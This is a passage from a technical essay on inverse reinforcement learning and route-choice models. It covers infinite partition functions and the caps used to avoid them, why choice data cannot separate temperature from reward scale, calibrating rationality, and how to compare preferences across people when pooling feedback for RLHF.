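In the two-phase estimate, 10 m of green street has a reward of −0.318 + 0.054 = −0.264. A pedestrian would therefore accept about 120 m of green street in place of 100 m of plain street, a sensible result that the standard estimator would not have produced. But the estimate still gives every metre of walking a negative reward.

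The capped model's better log-likelihood is weaker evidence than it looks. Oyama set the cap using the recorded routes, and removing routes that nobody took raises the probability of the rest for any given coefficients. The capped model also predicted held-out walks better (an average log-likelihood of −3.705 per walk against −3.977), but Oyama had again set the cap using all the walks, including the held-out ones. When Oyama used only the estimation sample, the tightest cap excluded 22 per cent of held-out walks on average, giving them a probability of zero.

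The search can also fail without positive attributes. Tran, Mai and Ha simulated travellers who disliked travel time and every kind of turn, on 20 random networks with cycles. The standard estimator succeeded in between 2.5 and 85 per cent of runs, depending on the network. Their alternative solves for the coefficients and the values V together in one convex optimisation problem, with each V constrained to be at least the value given by the soft Bellman equation. Since a lower V at the origin raises the likelihood, the optimum satisfies the equation exactly. This method succeeded in every run on 15 of the 20 networks, but on one large network it succeeded in only 47.5 per cent of runs, against 85 per cent for the standard estimator. The alternative method has no step cap, so it can find an admissible answer that the usual search misses, but it still excludes rewards for which Z is infinite.

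A bad search can also go unnoticed. Tran and colleagues fitted the standard model twice to 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, starting the search from different parameter values. The first run ended with a U-turn coefficient of −1.58 and an average log-likelihood of −4.37, and the second with −4.46 and −3.44. Both coefficients are plausible for drivers who dislike U-turns, and only the first run's lower log-likelihood shows that it stopped short of the best fit.

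### Limits on cost

A cap on steps is a special case of a cap on cost. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) excludes any route whose accumulated cost exceeds a limit, where the cost may be travel time, battery charge or the number of links. The moves open to a traveller then depend on the cost accumulated so far, so the paper adds this total to the state. If every move has a positive cost, the total rises with each move and no state can recur. The matrix M then has no cycles, and its equations have exactly one solution whatever the rewards are.

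They tested this on the Sioux Falls network with a coefficient of +1 on travel time, so the simulated travellers gained reward from spending longer on the road. The standard model failed at every limit they tried, from 10 to 25 links. Unlike Oyama, they generated the data from the constrained model, so the true coefficients may not have been admissible in the standard one. If any round trip had a positive total reward, no search could have succeeded.

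The constrained model could be fitted each time, but its average log-likelihood fell from −4.70 with a limit of 10 links to −23.90 with a limit of 25. That is about 1.3 for each extra link, close to the 1.15 expected if travellers chose with equal probability among the 3.2 links that leave an average node. The simulated travellers apparently wandered almost at random until the limit forced them to finish, so the limit largely determined how long they travelled.

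On the Borlänge trips, where all the estimated coefficients are negative, limiting the number of links barely changed the estimates. The travel-time coefficient was −2.51 with a maximum of 106 links, the length of the longest recorded trip, and −2.49 without a limit. The other coefficients were also close. The constrained model took about 50 times as much computation.

### Continuous actions

If an action can be any number, such as the force on a lever, the sum over actions becomes an integral and can be infinite within a single step. A reward of k·a for force a gives the weight exp(ka/α), whose integral over all real numbers is infinite for every k. If forces can only be positive, the integral is finite only when k is negative, so again the reward must be negative. A quadratic reward, −(w/2)(a − m)² with w positive, gives a finite integral and a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance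 α/w.

A penalty that grows without limit may still grow too slowly for the integral to be finite. The reward −k ln(1 + |a|) gives the weight (1 + |a|)^(−k/α), whose integral is finite only if k > α. As in the park example, a higher temperature can rule out preferences that were admissible before. Limiting the range of a avoids the problem, but if the demonstrator prefers larger forces, the most likely force is the maximum the analyst chose.

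(Chance outcomes with heavy tails can also make Z infinite, for reasons that belong with the treatment of risk.)

### What each remedy assumes about the demonstrator

The simplest remedy is a finite horizon. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute Z exactly over all trajectories up to the length of the longest demonstration. This makes Z finite for any finite rewards, but it assumes that nobody could have walked further than the longest recorded walk. In the park, that assumption can change the sign of the inferred reward. For a walker who averages 9.7 laps and never walks more than ten, with three paths and α = 1, the best-fitting reward per lap is −1.20 without a cap, −1.11 with a cap of twenty laps, and +0.37 with a cap of ten. Under the ten-lap cap, the model implies that the walker enjoys the laps and stops because time is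 up, whereas the other two models imply that the walker dislikes the laps and keeps going by chance.

Loosening the cap moves Oyama's estimates in the same direction, though much less. As the permitted detour rose from 1.25 to 2 times the minimum number of steps, the length coefficient went from −0.265 to −0.284 and the crosswalk coefficient from −0.785 to −0.817. Oyama suggests that a looser cap lets in more long detours and loops, so the estimated penalty on walking must rise to keep them unlikely.

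A limit is well founded when it describes a real constraint on the demonstrator, rather than just the length of the longest recorded trip. Tran, Mai and Hoang give the example of an electric car that must recharge at certain places. In their small network, the shortest route has a probability of 0.644 when the battery holds 5 units of energy. When it holds 3, the only feasible route is the longest, with two charging stops. An analyst who left out the battery might conclude that a driver who always takes this route prefers long routes.

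The effect of discounting depends on the version of the model. When rewards are discounted, the soft Bellman equations have a finite solution for any discount factor γ below one. The sum over trajectories of every length still diverges in the park, although Ziebart and colleagues state that Z always converges with discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of 2 per lap, even endless laps cost only 20 in total, so every walk has a weight of at least e⁻²⁰, and infinitely many such weights add up to infinity. Without discounting, the same sum was 1.68. If γ is instead the probability that the walk continues after each lap, it multiplies x, so a cost of 1 per lap becomes admissible only when γ is below 0.906.

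In the soft Bellman version, γ = 0.9 makes a penalty of 1 per lap admissible and predicts about 7.9 laps, but this assumes that the walker gives a reward seven steps away less than half the weight of an immediate one. Oyama doubts that travellers discount so heavily on ordinary networks, though an earlier study by Oyama and Hato used discounting to describe drivers' short-sighted route choices in gridlock during a disaster.

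Researchers have most often avoided the problem by including only attributes that travellers dislike and adding a large fixed penalty for U-turns. Oyama shows that even this doesn't guarantee a finite Z, and it also builds in strong assumptions. The Yokohama model's U-turn penalty of 10 was not estimated from the data. With walking distance valued at −0.318 per 10 m, the penalty makes turning round as bad as walking an extra 314 m. Selecting data can have a similar effect. Before fitting their taxi model, Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, and their restriction to reasonably good routes also limited cycles. These choices make sense for predicting how a driver gets to a destination, but they remove much of the evidence about drivers who go round in circles on purpose.

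Changing the choice rule does not remove the problem either. In *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium*, Yao and Zhang (2026) replace the softmax with a wider family of rules, some of which give unattractive roads a probability of exactly zero, but they still need extra conditions for the undiscounted problem to be well posed.

These restrictions matter most when people want the activity itself. People stroll, browse and play games with no destination in mind, and they can often repeat a step as many times as they like. Even before any data are collected, an uncapped, undiscounted model rules out the possibility that such a step is worth as much as being finished. More data cannot correct this. A million walkers who each average a hundred laps would give a very precise estimate of −1.11 per lap, and the small standard error would make it look well established that they dislike the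 laps. An analyst should therefore check whether the model could have returned a positive estimate before treating a negative one as a finding.

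## Why choices cannot separate temperature from reward scale, and what can

The walker's choices can show which route the walker prefers, but not how strongly. In every version of the model, the three-to-one split determines only the reward gap divided by α, which is 1.10. A gap of 1.10 with α = 1, a gap of 2.20 with α = 2, and a gap of 110 with α = 100 all fit the data equally well.

Problems with many steps don't help. Multiply every reward and the temperature by the same positive number k, and try the values kQ and kV in the soft Bellman equations, here with a discount factor γ:

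kr + γE[kV(s′)] = k(r + γE[V(s′)]) = kQ(s,a)

kα ln Σ exp(kQ/(kα)) = k · α ln Σ exp(Q/α) = kV(s)

exp((kQ − kV)/(kα)) = exp((Q − V)/α) = π(a|s).

The new values solve the equations, and k cancels from the policy. In the trajectory formula it cancels immediately, because only R/α appears there. It cancels in the Boltzmann-rational version too, since multiplying all rewards by k multiplies the optimal values Q∗ by k. Weak preferences with little noise and strong preferences with a lot of noise therefore give every possible record the same probability. (This is a simple case of a general result, that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they err.)

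The proof holds for any rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, so it also covers new environments. If an analyst watched the walker in another city, or reversed all the one-way streets, the pair (kr, kα) would predict the new behaviour exactly as well as (r, α). The proof does assume one temperature throughout, and temperatures that vary between people or situations raise separate problems.

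A walker who takes the short way every day is the extreme case. The probability of n short walks in a row is (1 + exp(−gap/α))⁻ⁿ, which keeps rising as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Software returns a finite number only if a prior, or a penalty on large rewards, pulls the estimate back. For the same set of walks, the estimate then depends on how wide the prior is. With α = 1, a hundred short walks, and a normal prior on the gap centred on zero, the most probable gap is 3.4 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 7.2 if it is 10.

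Researchers who test methods on simulated tasks can choose this prior sensibly because they know roughly how large the rewards are, which they don't know for a person walking home. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present QVIRL, which infers a probability distribution over rewards. They start the prior's standard deviation at 50 for a simulated moon landing and at 1 for a simulated motorway, to "roughly track the magnitude of rewards" in each.

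In these models, we can learn more about the size of the gap from an erratic walker than from a perfectly consistent one, because we infer the size from how often the walker errs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a version of this for comparisons between stretches of behaviour. With a known β and unlimited data, noisy comparisons determine the reward more closely than error-free ones, which reveal only how the stretches rank. The paper adds that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If mistakes don't become rarer as the gap grows at the rate the softmax predicts, the extra information is spurious.

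### What a second environment adds

Other ambiguities do shrink when the analyst sees more environments. The main one is potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, which leaves softmax behaviour unchanged as well as optimal behaviour. To see why, try the values V − Φ in the soft Bellman equations. The potential of the next state cancels, leaving

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

With no discounting, an analyst could add 5 to the reward for entering a street, subtract 5 from the reward for leaving it, and predict exactly the same walks. These changes lower the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, so the softmax gives the same probabilities.

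Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy in the causal-entropy model. For a known α, they are the rewards of the form

r(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state and turns out to be the soft value function V. With n states and m actions, there are nm rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(m − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one value of v per state. If α is also unknown, one more number is free, except when the demonstrator acts uniformly at random.

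Suppose a walker at a junction can take High Street, which leads to a café, or Mill Lane, which leads to a library. The walker takes High Street eight times in nine, so the log-odds are ln 8 = 2.08. This could reflect a liking for the street, for the café, or for some mixture of the two. Then roadworks swap the ends, so that High Street leads to the library, and the walker takes it only two times in three, with log-odds of ln 2 = 0.69. If the roadworks change nothing else, and there is no discounting, then

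(street gap + destination gap)/α = 2.08

(street gap − destination gap)/α = 0.69.

The street gap is therefore 1.39α and the destination gap is 0.69α. The swap has separated the two likings and shown that the one for the street is twice as strong as the one for the destination, but both gaps still depend on α.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two demonstrators share the same reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant. The theorem takes α as known. Without that assumption, the two policies determine r/α up to a constant, so the reward itself could still be multiplied by any positive number. Ratios of reward differences, such as

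(r₁ − r₂)/(r₃ − r₄),

survive both changes, because the constant cancels in each difference and the multiplier cancels in the ratio.

The theorem also requires a reward that depends only on the state and the action. If reward may also depend on the outcome, an analyst can shift reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Skalse and colleagues show that when an action's outcome probabilities differ in a new environment, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can imply any average reward for that action in the new one.

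In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner picks the environments where the demonstrator acts, aiming to infer a reward that still works when the dynamics change. In tests with 100 random mazes, one version of the method performed as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal. A demonstrator who wanders evenly in such a maze shows that all the ordinary squares have the same reward.

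Villin and colleagues assume a known temperature in their main analysis. In an appendix, they consider a demonstrator whose true rationality coefficient is β_E when the learner assumes β. They treat this demonstrator as having coefficient β and a rescaled reward, (β_E/β)·r. The learner then recovers the rescaled reward, however many mazes it chooses, so more demonstrations do not remove the resulting loss. If the mismatch is small enough for their analysis to apply, their bound on this loss grows with (β_E/β − 1)², so the bound is four times as large when the ratio is 20 per cent away from 1 as when it is 10 per cent away.

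### Fixing the scale by convention

Economists fix the scale before estimating a discrete-choice model. In a logit model, they usually set the scale of the Gumbel shocks to 1, which gives each shock a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64. In a two-option probit model, where the shocks are normal, the corresponding convention sets the variance of their difference to 1. Our walker's gap is 1.10 under the logit convention and 0.67 under the probit convention. The lower probit figure reflects the change of convention and doesn't mean that the walker cares less about the short way.

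*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention to carry a reward from one environment to another. It sets the temperature in the original environment to 1 "without loss of generality", so reward is measured in units of that temperature. The temperature in the new environment then has meaning only relative to the original one. To deal with shaping, the paper also fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, for example by setting one option's reward to zero in every state. This determines the level of the reward but not its scale.

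Ratios of coefficients don't depend on reward scale, which is why economists often report how much of one thing a person would give up for another. In Oyama's estimates for pedestrians in Yokohama, from the previous section, the capped model's coefficients for walking distance and crosswalks are both about 16 per cent smaller than the standard model's when greenery is included. But the trade-off between the two is almost the same, since a crosswalk is as bad as 29 m of plain walking in one model and 30 m in the other.

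A ratio is unreliable when the data leave its denominator close to zero, because a small change in the denominator can then make the ratio enormous or reverse its sign. An analyst who wants to express preferences in metres therefore needs good evidence that people care about distance.

### When a wrong scale matters

Often the scale makes no difference. An app that only has to recommend the better route will recommend the short way whether the gap is 1.10 or 110. More generally, multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policies are optimal. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity left by most kinds of data is harmless if the goal is to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. (Error-free comparisons are an exception. When outcomes are uncertain, an order of preference doesn't say which gambles are worth taking.)

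The scale matters once the reward is combined with another quantity whose size is fixed independently. Suppose the short way passes a school, and the app's designers subtract 1.5 units for each walker sent past it. From the same behaviour, an analyst who assumes α = 1 infers a gap of 1.10, which is smaller than the penalty, so the app recommends the long way. An analyst who assumes α = 2 infers a gap of 2.20, so the app recommends the short way.

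An entropy bonus is another such quantity, and it explains the loss that Villin and colleagues calculate. Their criterion scores a policy by its reward plus a fixed weight on its entropy. If the true reward gap is 1.10 and the assumed temperature is 1, the best policy by this criterion takes the short way 75 per cent of the time and scores ln 4 = 1.39 (counting the long way's reward as zero). If the demonstrator's temperature is actually 0.5, they take the short way 90 per cent of the time, and the learner infers a gap of 2.20. The learner's policy therefore also takes the short way 90 per cent of the time, and it scores 1.31. A learner that always took the better route would lose nothing from the same mistake.

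Confidence also depends on the scale. Suppose the analyst considers only two possibilities, equally likely at first: the short way is better by 1 unit, or the long way is. Each short walk multiplies the odds in favour of the short way by exp(β), and each long walk divides them by the same factor. After three short walks and one long one, the odds are exp(2β), so the probability that the short way is better is 88 per cent for β = 1 and 99.995 per cent for β = 5. A machine that asks the walker whenever this probability is below 95 per cent would ask if β = 1 and go ahead if β = 5.

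### Why a wrong β still distorts the answer

A larger reward can always make up for a smaller β, but researchers still find that assuming the wrong β makes results much worse. This happens because their methods don't let the reward change size freely. In the confidence example, both candidate gaps were exactly 1 unit, so the reward could not shrink when β rose.

With more than one feature, fixing the size of the weights can turn an error about scale into an error about what the person cares about. Suppose a walker values shade with weight 0.50 and quiet with weight 0.87, and the analyst considers only pairs of weights whose squares add up to 1. The walker makes many choices between routes that differ by one unit of shade, and many between routes that differ by one unit of quiet. With β = 1, the walker picks the shadier route 62 per cent of the time and the quieter route 70 per cent of the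 time. The table gives the best-fitting weights with unlimited data.

| True β | Assumed β | Weight on shade | Weight on quiet | Ratio of quiet to shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.15 |

At an assumed β of 5, a walker with a weight of 0.50 on shade should pick the shadier route 92 per cent of the time. This walker picks it only 62 per cent of the time, which suggests near-indifference to shade. But the weights can't both be small, so the weight on quiet must be close to 1. At an assumed β of 0.2, the model predicts a nearly even split whatever the weights, and the best-fitting weights are nearly proportional to how far each percentage exceeds 50. These weights happen to be close to the true ones. If the size of the reward were unconstrained, all these fits would give the same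 ratio between the weights, 1.73.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with candidate rewards of fixed size and gives a related reason why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. When a person's choice is worse than the best one by some gap, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β·gap), so a few mistakes can rule out the true reward if the assumed β is high. For a walker whose true gap is 1.10, one long walk has a probability of 0.25 at β = 1, 0.004 at β = 5 and 0.00002 at β = 10. At β = 0.2 the probability is 0.45, so one mistake is weak evidence against the true reward.

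They also argue that underestimating β is safe when the person never makes mistakes, because the true reward then maximises the likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. This claim is too strong, since their proof omits the softmax denominator and the shade-and-quiet example contradicts it. If a walker always takes the shadier and the quieter route, the learner infers equal weights of 0.71 for any assumed β, whatever the true weights are. Equal weights predict all of those choices correctly, so the error would go unnoticed until the walker had to give up shade for quiet.

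### Calibration on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues address this by measuring β first. They give a person a reward function, ask for feedback that follows it, and find the β that makes this feedback most probable. Because the reward is known, only β is left to estimate. They then use the fitted β to infer a reward they don't know.

Their main tests took place on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward function assigned a value to each colour, and the squares of the four values added up to 1. The learner considered 1,000 such functions. Simulated people gave one of three kinds of feedback:

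- demonstrations, in which they moved through the grid themselves;
- comparisons, in which they picked the better of two trajectories;
- emergency stops, in which they chose the point at which to halt a robot's planned trajectory.

For calibration, each simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. The learner then received five more pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. The fitted β was close to the true value, with average errors of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops.

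The researchers compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with the true value. They mainly measured regret, scaled so that 0 means the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 means behaviour no better than random. When people were much noisier than a β of 1 implies, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true value. All three did about equally well when people were more consistent than a β of 1 implies.

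On a second measure, the squared distance between the inferred and true values of the four colours, the default was worse in that case too. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to constant shifts in the reward, which can leave behaviour unchanged. Another possible reason, illustrated by the last row of the table above, is that assuming too low a β can distort the ratio between two weights even when every preference has the right sign. Either way, underestimating β can produce good behaviour even when the inferred values are inaccurate.

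The fitted β also helped with some simulated people whose mistakes were systematic. In one test, the simulated people undervalued the future and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. Average regret was 0.37 (standard error 0.12) with the default, 0.11 (0.08) with the fitted β, and 0.05 (0.10) for a learner that knew the exact biases. Fitting β did not help with simulated optimists and pessimists, who misjudged how likely good outcomes were.

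The advice to err on the low side when estimating β applies to interpreting answers, and can fail when the machine also chooses which questions to ask. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, and using the default of 1 led the learner to undervalue comparisons. Using the correct β was particularly important there for choosing the questions.

In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were displayed as points per colour. The researchers made demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the player's piece keep sliding if they pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tried to infer the fifth, repeating this with each reward held out in turn, for a total of 35 trials. Fitting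 β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the learner chose between the two kinds of question (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. Because the 35 trials came from only seven people, these results are weak evidence about people in general.

Bajgar and colleagues also tested wrong values of β, using QVIRL on small grid worlds. They chose four values that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and trained QVIRL on every combination of assumed and true value. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They measured how much less probability the learner gave to the best action than the demonstrator did. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when the assumed β was lower than the true one, which treats the demonstrator as noisier than it was. Overall, slightly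 underestimating β was better than overestimating it.

The two studies agree, though they restrict the size of the reward differently. Ghosal and colleagues' candidate rewards all have the same size, so no amount of data can change the reward's size to compensate for an error in β. QVIRL's prior only makes some sizes more probable than others, so with enough data the inferred reward can in principle grow or shrink until it predicts the demonstrator's choices. The error in β then becomes an error in the size of the reward. Fifteen short demonstrations may be too few for that. Both studies used simulated demonstrators who mostly followed a softmax, so they provide little evidence about how often a real analyst would overestimate β.

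Calibration assumes that people pursue their own goals with the same β as they pursue points on a screen, which neither the gridworld nor the user study could test. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method supposes one can "incept" a reward into someone's head. The fitted β also depends on the units of reward. If the experimenters had doubled every displayed number and the participants had played exactly as before, the fitted β would have halved. We therefore cannot use a β measured in points to infer how strongly someone wants to get home unless we also know how many points getting home is worth.

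### Money as a unit

Money is a more familiar unit. Suppose the council charges a £1 toll on the short way, and the walker then takes each route half the time. The toll has cancelled the gap in reward, so the short way was worth £1 more than the long way. The original log-odds of 1.10 then put the temperature at £1/1.10, or about 91p. Both numbers are in pounds, so the analyst can compare them with other costs.

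This calculation assumes that a pound has the same value whatever the size of the toll, and that the toll changes neither the walker's temperature nor how they feel about the route. A toll of £2 would partly test these assumptions. Under the model, it should reverse the original split, so that the walker takes the short way one day in four. If the walker instead stops taking the short way in protest against tolls, the estimate of £1 is useless.

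No such check shows that a pound matters equally to different people. If a richer neighbour starts with the same three-to-one split and needs a £10 toll to reach an even one, the neighbour's preference is worth ten times as many pounds. The neighbour may care ten times as much about a quick walk home, or a pound may matter a tenth as much to them. Choices between routes and tolls fit both explanations, because the price in pounds is another ratio, the value of the quick walk divided by the value of a pound. An app that added up pounds would give the neighbour's preference ten times the weight in either case.

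### Response times

How long people take to choose carries information that the choices themselves lack. A standard account in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option over the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. Let the evidence start at zero and drift towards the better option at an average rate v, with variance σ² per second, and let the person decide when it reaches +a or −a. The probability P of choosing the better option then satisfies

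ln(P/(1 − P)) = 2av/σ²

and the average decision time is

T = (a/v)·(2P − 1).

The choice probability is a softmax again. If the drift v equals the reward gap, the temperature is σ²/(2a), so noisier evidence raises the temperature and a higher threshold lowers it.

Two walkers both choose the short way three times in four, but one takes 2 seconds on average to decide and the other takes 1. Since 2P − 1 is 0.5, the ratio v/a is 0.25 per second for the slower walker and 0.5 for the faster one. If both have the same threshold, the faster walker has twice the reward gap and twice the temperature, a difference that cannot be inferred from their choices. Decision times remain informative even when someone always picks the same option, because T then approaches a/v, which is still smaller for a larger gap.

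But the faster walker might be less cautious. Halving a and σ² while keeping v the same produces the same choices in half the time, with the same reward gap. Multiplying a, v and σ by a common factor changes neither choices nor times, so here too the analyst has to fix one of them. Reading decision times as strength of preference requires assuming that everyone is equally cautious and converts reward into drift at the same rate. The analyst must also subtract the time people spend seeing the options and pressing a button.

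*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) relies on a weaker assumption, only that people decide faster when the difference in value is larger. It gives a condition on response times under which the data reveal which option someone prefers, whatever the distribution of the noise. When that condition holds, we can infer the direction of a preference without assuming Gumbel or normal noise. To measure a reward gap in definite units, however, we would still need to know how decision time depends on the difference in value.

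The data also have to include response times. An experimenter who shows people two routes on a screen can record when each person answers, but a GPS trace of a walk home doesn't show when the walker decided. Someone who has taken the same route for years may not decide at all, so they could turn quickly at the usual corner out of habit, even if they hardly care which way they go.

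## What happens when temperature differs between people and situations

Ann and Ben want to walk home together, and an app must choose route A or B for them. When they walk alone, Ann takes A 90 per cent of the time and Ben takes B 70 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes α = 1 for both converts their log-odds into reward gaps of 2.20 in favour of A for Ann and 0.85 in favour of B for Ben, so the sum favours A by 1.35.

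If Ann and Ben have the same unknown temperature, A stays ahead whatever that temperature is, because it scales both of their reward gaps equally. If their temperatures differ, the sum of their reward gaps is 2.20α_Ann − 0.85α_Ben, and B is ahead if Ben's temperature is more than 2.6 times Ann's. Ben may care more than Ann about the route but be less attentive when choosing. Their choices can't rule this out, because each person's choices determine only their reward gap divided by their temperature.

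A difference of that size is plausible. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known for each choice. The slope relating this gap to the log-odds, which plays the role of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people, a factor of six. The slope combines the effects of eyesight, attention and effort, and judging angles is different from wanting something, so these data are only indirect evidence about preferences.

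### Pooling choices instead of adding rewards

The analyst could instead pool the choices. If Ann and Ben each contribute the same number of walks, A makes up 60 per cent of the pool, for log-odds of 0.41. A still comes out ahead, but pooling limits how much one person can count, while adding log-odds does not. Suppose Ann took A 99 per cent of the time, and Ben and a third friend each took B 80 per cent of the time. Adding the log-odds favours A by 1.82, but A makes up only 46 per cent of the pooled choices, so pooling favours B.

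Pooling is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward fitted to people's comparisons of its answers. The usual model of these comparisons is Bradley–Terry, a softmax over two options, with a single reward for everyone. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person this reward describes a "mythical user" and ask how well a system that serves this user works for real ones.

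Which option wins more pooled comparisons can depend on β, even if everyone has the same β. Suppose 40 per cent of people get 1 unit more reward from A than from B, and the other 60 per cent get 0.3 units more from B than from A. Averaged over everyone, the gain from choosing A is 0.40 and the gain from choosing B is 0.18, so A is better. At β = 1, A wins 55 per cent of pooled comparisons. At β = 10, it wins only 43 per cent, because people with weak preferences choose almost as consistently as people with strong ones, and the result is close to a majority vote.

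Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, then for any method there are populations where the best achievable average utility exceeds what the method delivers by a factor of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so the method may achieve only 40 per cent of what was possible, however many people take part. The standard pooled fit can do about twice as badly when β is large. These results assume that everyone's utility lies on a common scale from 0 to 1. Differences in temperature add to this loss.

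### A common unit

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. Each person's choices give a reward scale for that person, and adding rewards across people requires an exchange rate between the scales. An analyst who sets α = 1 for everyone has chosen a rate, perhaps without noticing. If Ann and Ben each choose between two options, and Ann picks her better option as reliably as Ben picks his, the difference in reward between the options is counted as the same size for both.

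The idea behind that rate goes back to 1881, when the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested measuring utility in just noticeable differences, the smallest differences a person can perceive. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that data on consumer choices are then enough to compare utility between people. An earlier version, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016), derives a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is the inverse of their just noticeable difference. Log-odds give the same weights, because if a just noticeable difference is the gap at which someone picks the better option three times in four, it equals α ln 3, and dividing by it amounts to dividing by the temperature α.

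This unit is attractive because it needs only people's choices and applies one rule to everyone. The essay *Welfare economics* defends a related unit, the just perceivable increment of happiness, partly on the principle that a preference at least half of people can perceive should prevail over a contrary one that the rest can't. But perception is only one source of noise in choices. If Ben starts choosing while looking at his phone and his temperature doubles, his log-odds fall to 0.42 and his preference counts half as much, although the walk matters to him as much as before. People can also perceive finer differences without feeling more strongly. A wine expert may notice fifty steps between the worst bottle and the best where a beginner notices five, without enjoying the best one ten times as much.

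An alternative is to set each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0. Dividing by a person's range cancels the temperature, so Ben's preferences no longer count for less because he is inattentive. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* summarises an argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman that this is the only correct way to compare preferences if they have a bounded numerical scale, and that they cannot be compared without bounds. The rule assumes everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes, which seems wrong for someone who hardly minds which they get.

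| Rule | Ann's gap for A | Ben's gap for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same temperature, α = 1 | 2.20 | 0.85 | A by 1.35 |
| Ben's temperature is 3, Ann's is 1 | 2.20 | 2.54 | B by 0.34 |
| Best option 1, worst option 0 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The tie also depends on which routes are listed. Suppose the app adds route C, which Ann ranks between A and B, and which Ben ranks below A by three times the gap between A and B. Ann's preference for A over B still spans her full range, but Ben's preference for B over A shrinks to 0.25 of his, so A wins by 0.75. Hausman's rule avoids this by using a person's whole ranking of outcomes, but no analyst observes that ranking. The upper bound that the optimality variable requires doesn't supply a unit either, because it leaves the bottom of each person's scale free.

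When people give scores out of 100, the same problem appears in how they use the rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a separate slope and offset for each of 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers in a dataset called PRISM, pulling each estimate towards the group average. The typical error in predicting a person's held-out scores was 23.3 points, down from 25.5 with one slope and offset for everyone. Most of this gain came from differences in baseline rather than slope. The correction leaves a person's ranking of answers unchanged as long as their slope is positive, but it changes any sum of scores across people. A steep slope could still mean either that someone feels strongly or that they like extreme numbers.

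### Estimating each person's expertise

Many recent methods avoid the comparison by assuming that everyone wants the same thing. They fit one reward for the group and a separate β for each person as a measure of expertise or reliability. If Ann's log-odds of choosing A are 2.20 and a colleague's are 0.85, their shared reward gap cancels in the ratio, so Ann's β is 2.6 times the colleague's.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates demonstrators' expertise from their demonstrations on a simulated four-legged robot, without labels for who is skilled. When all the demonstrators had low expertise, the estimates were less accurate with fewer demonstrators, though the resulting imitation held up. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* treats each person's imperfection as a limit on which rewards are possible, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Each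 additional demonstrator can therefore narrow the set of possible rewards, provided that the same reward underlies everyone's behaviour.

If Ann and Ben share a reward, Ann can prefer A while Ben prefers B only if one of them has a negative β and so tends to pick the worse route. We can't tell from their choices which one it is. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let β depend on facts about the person, such as age, and interpret zero or negative values as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". To separate β from reward, they fix one term of the formula for β in advance. If that term is a constant 1 and the other terms average zero, the average person is an expert by definition.

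*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does the reverse, giving each type of person their own reward and no separate temperature. In this model, Ben likes B, and anyone who chooses erratically appears to have weak preferences. Both approaches perfectly fit choices between a single pair of routes.

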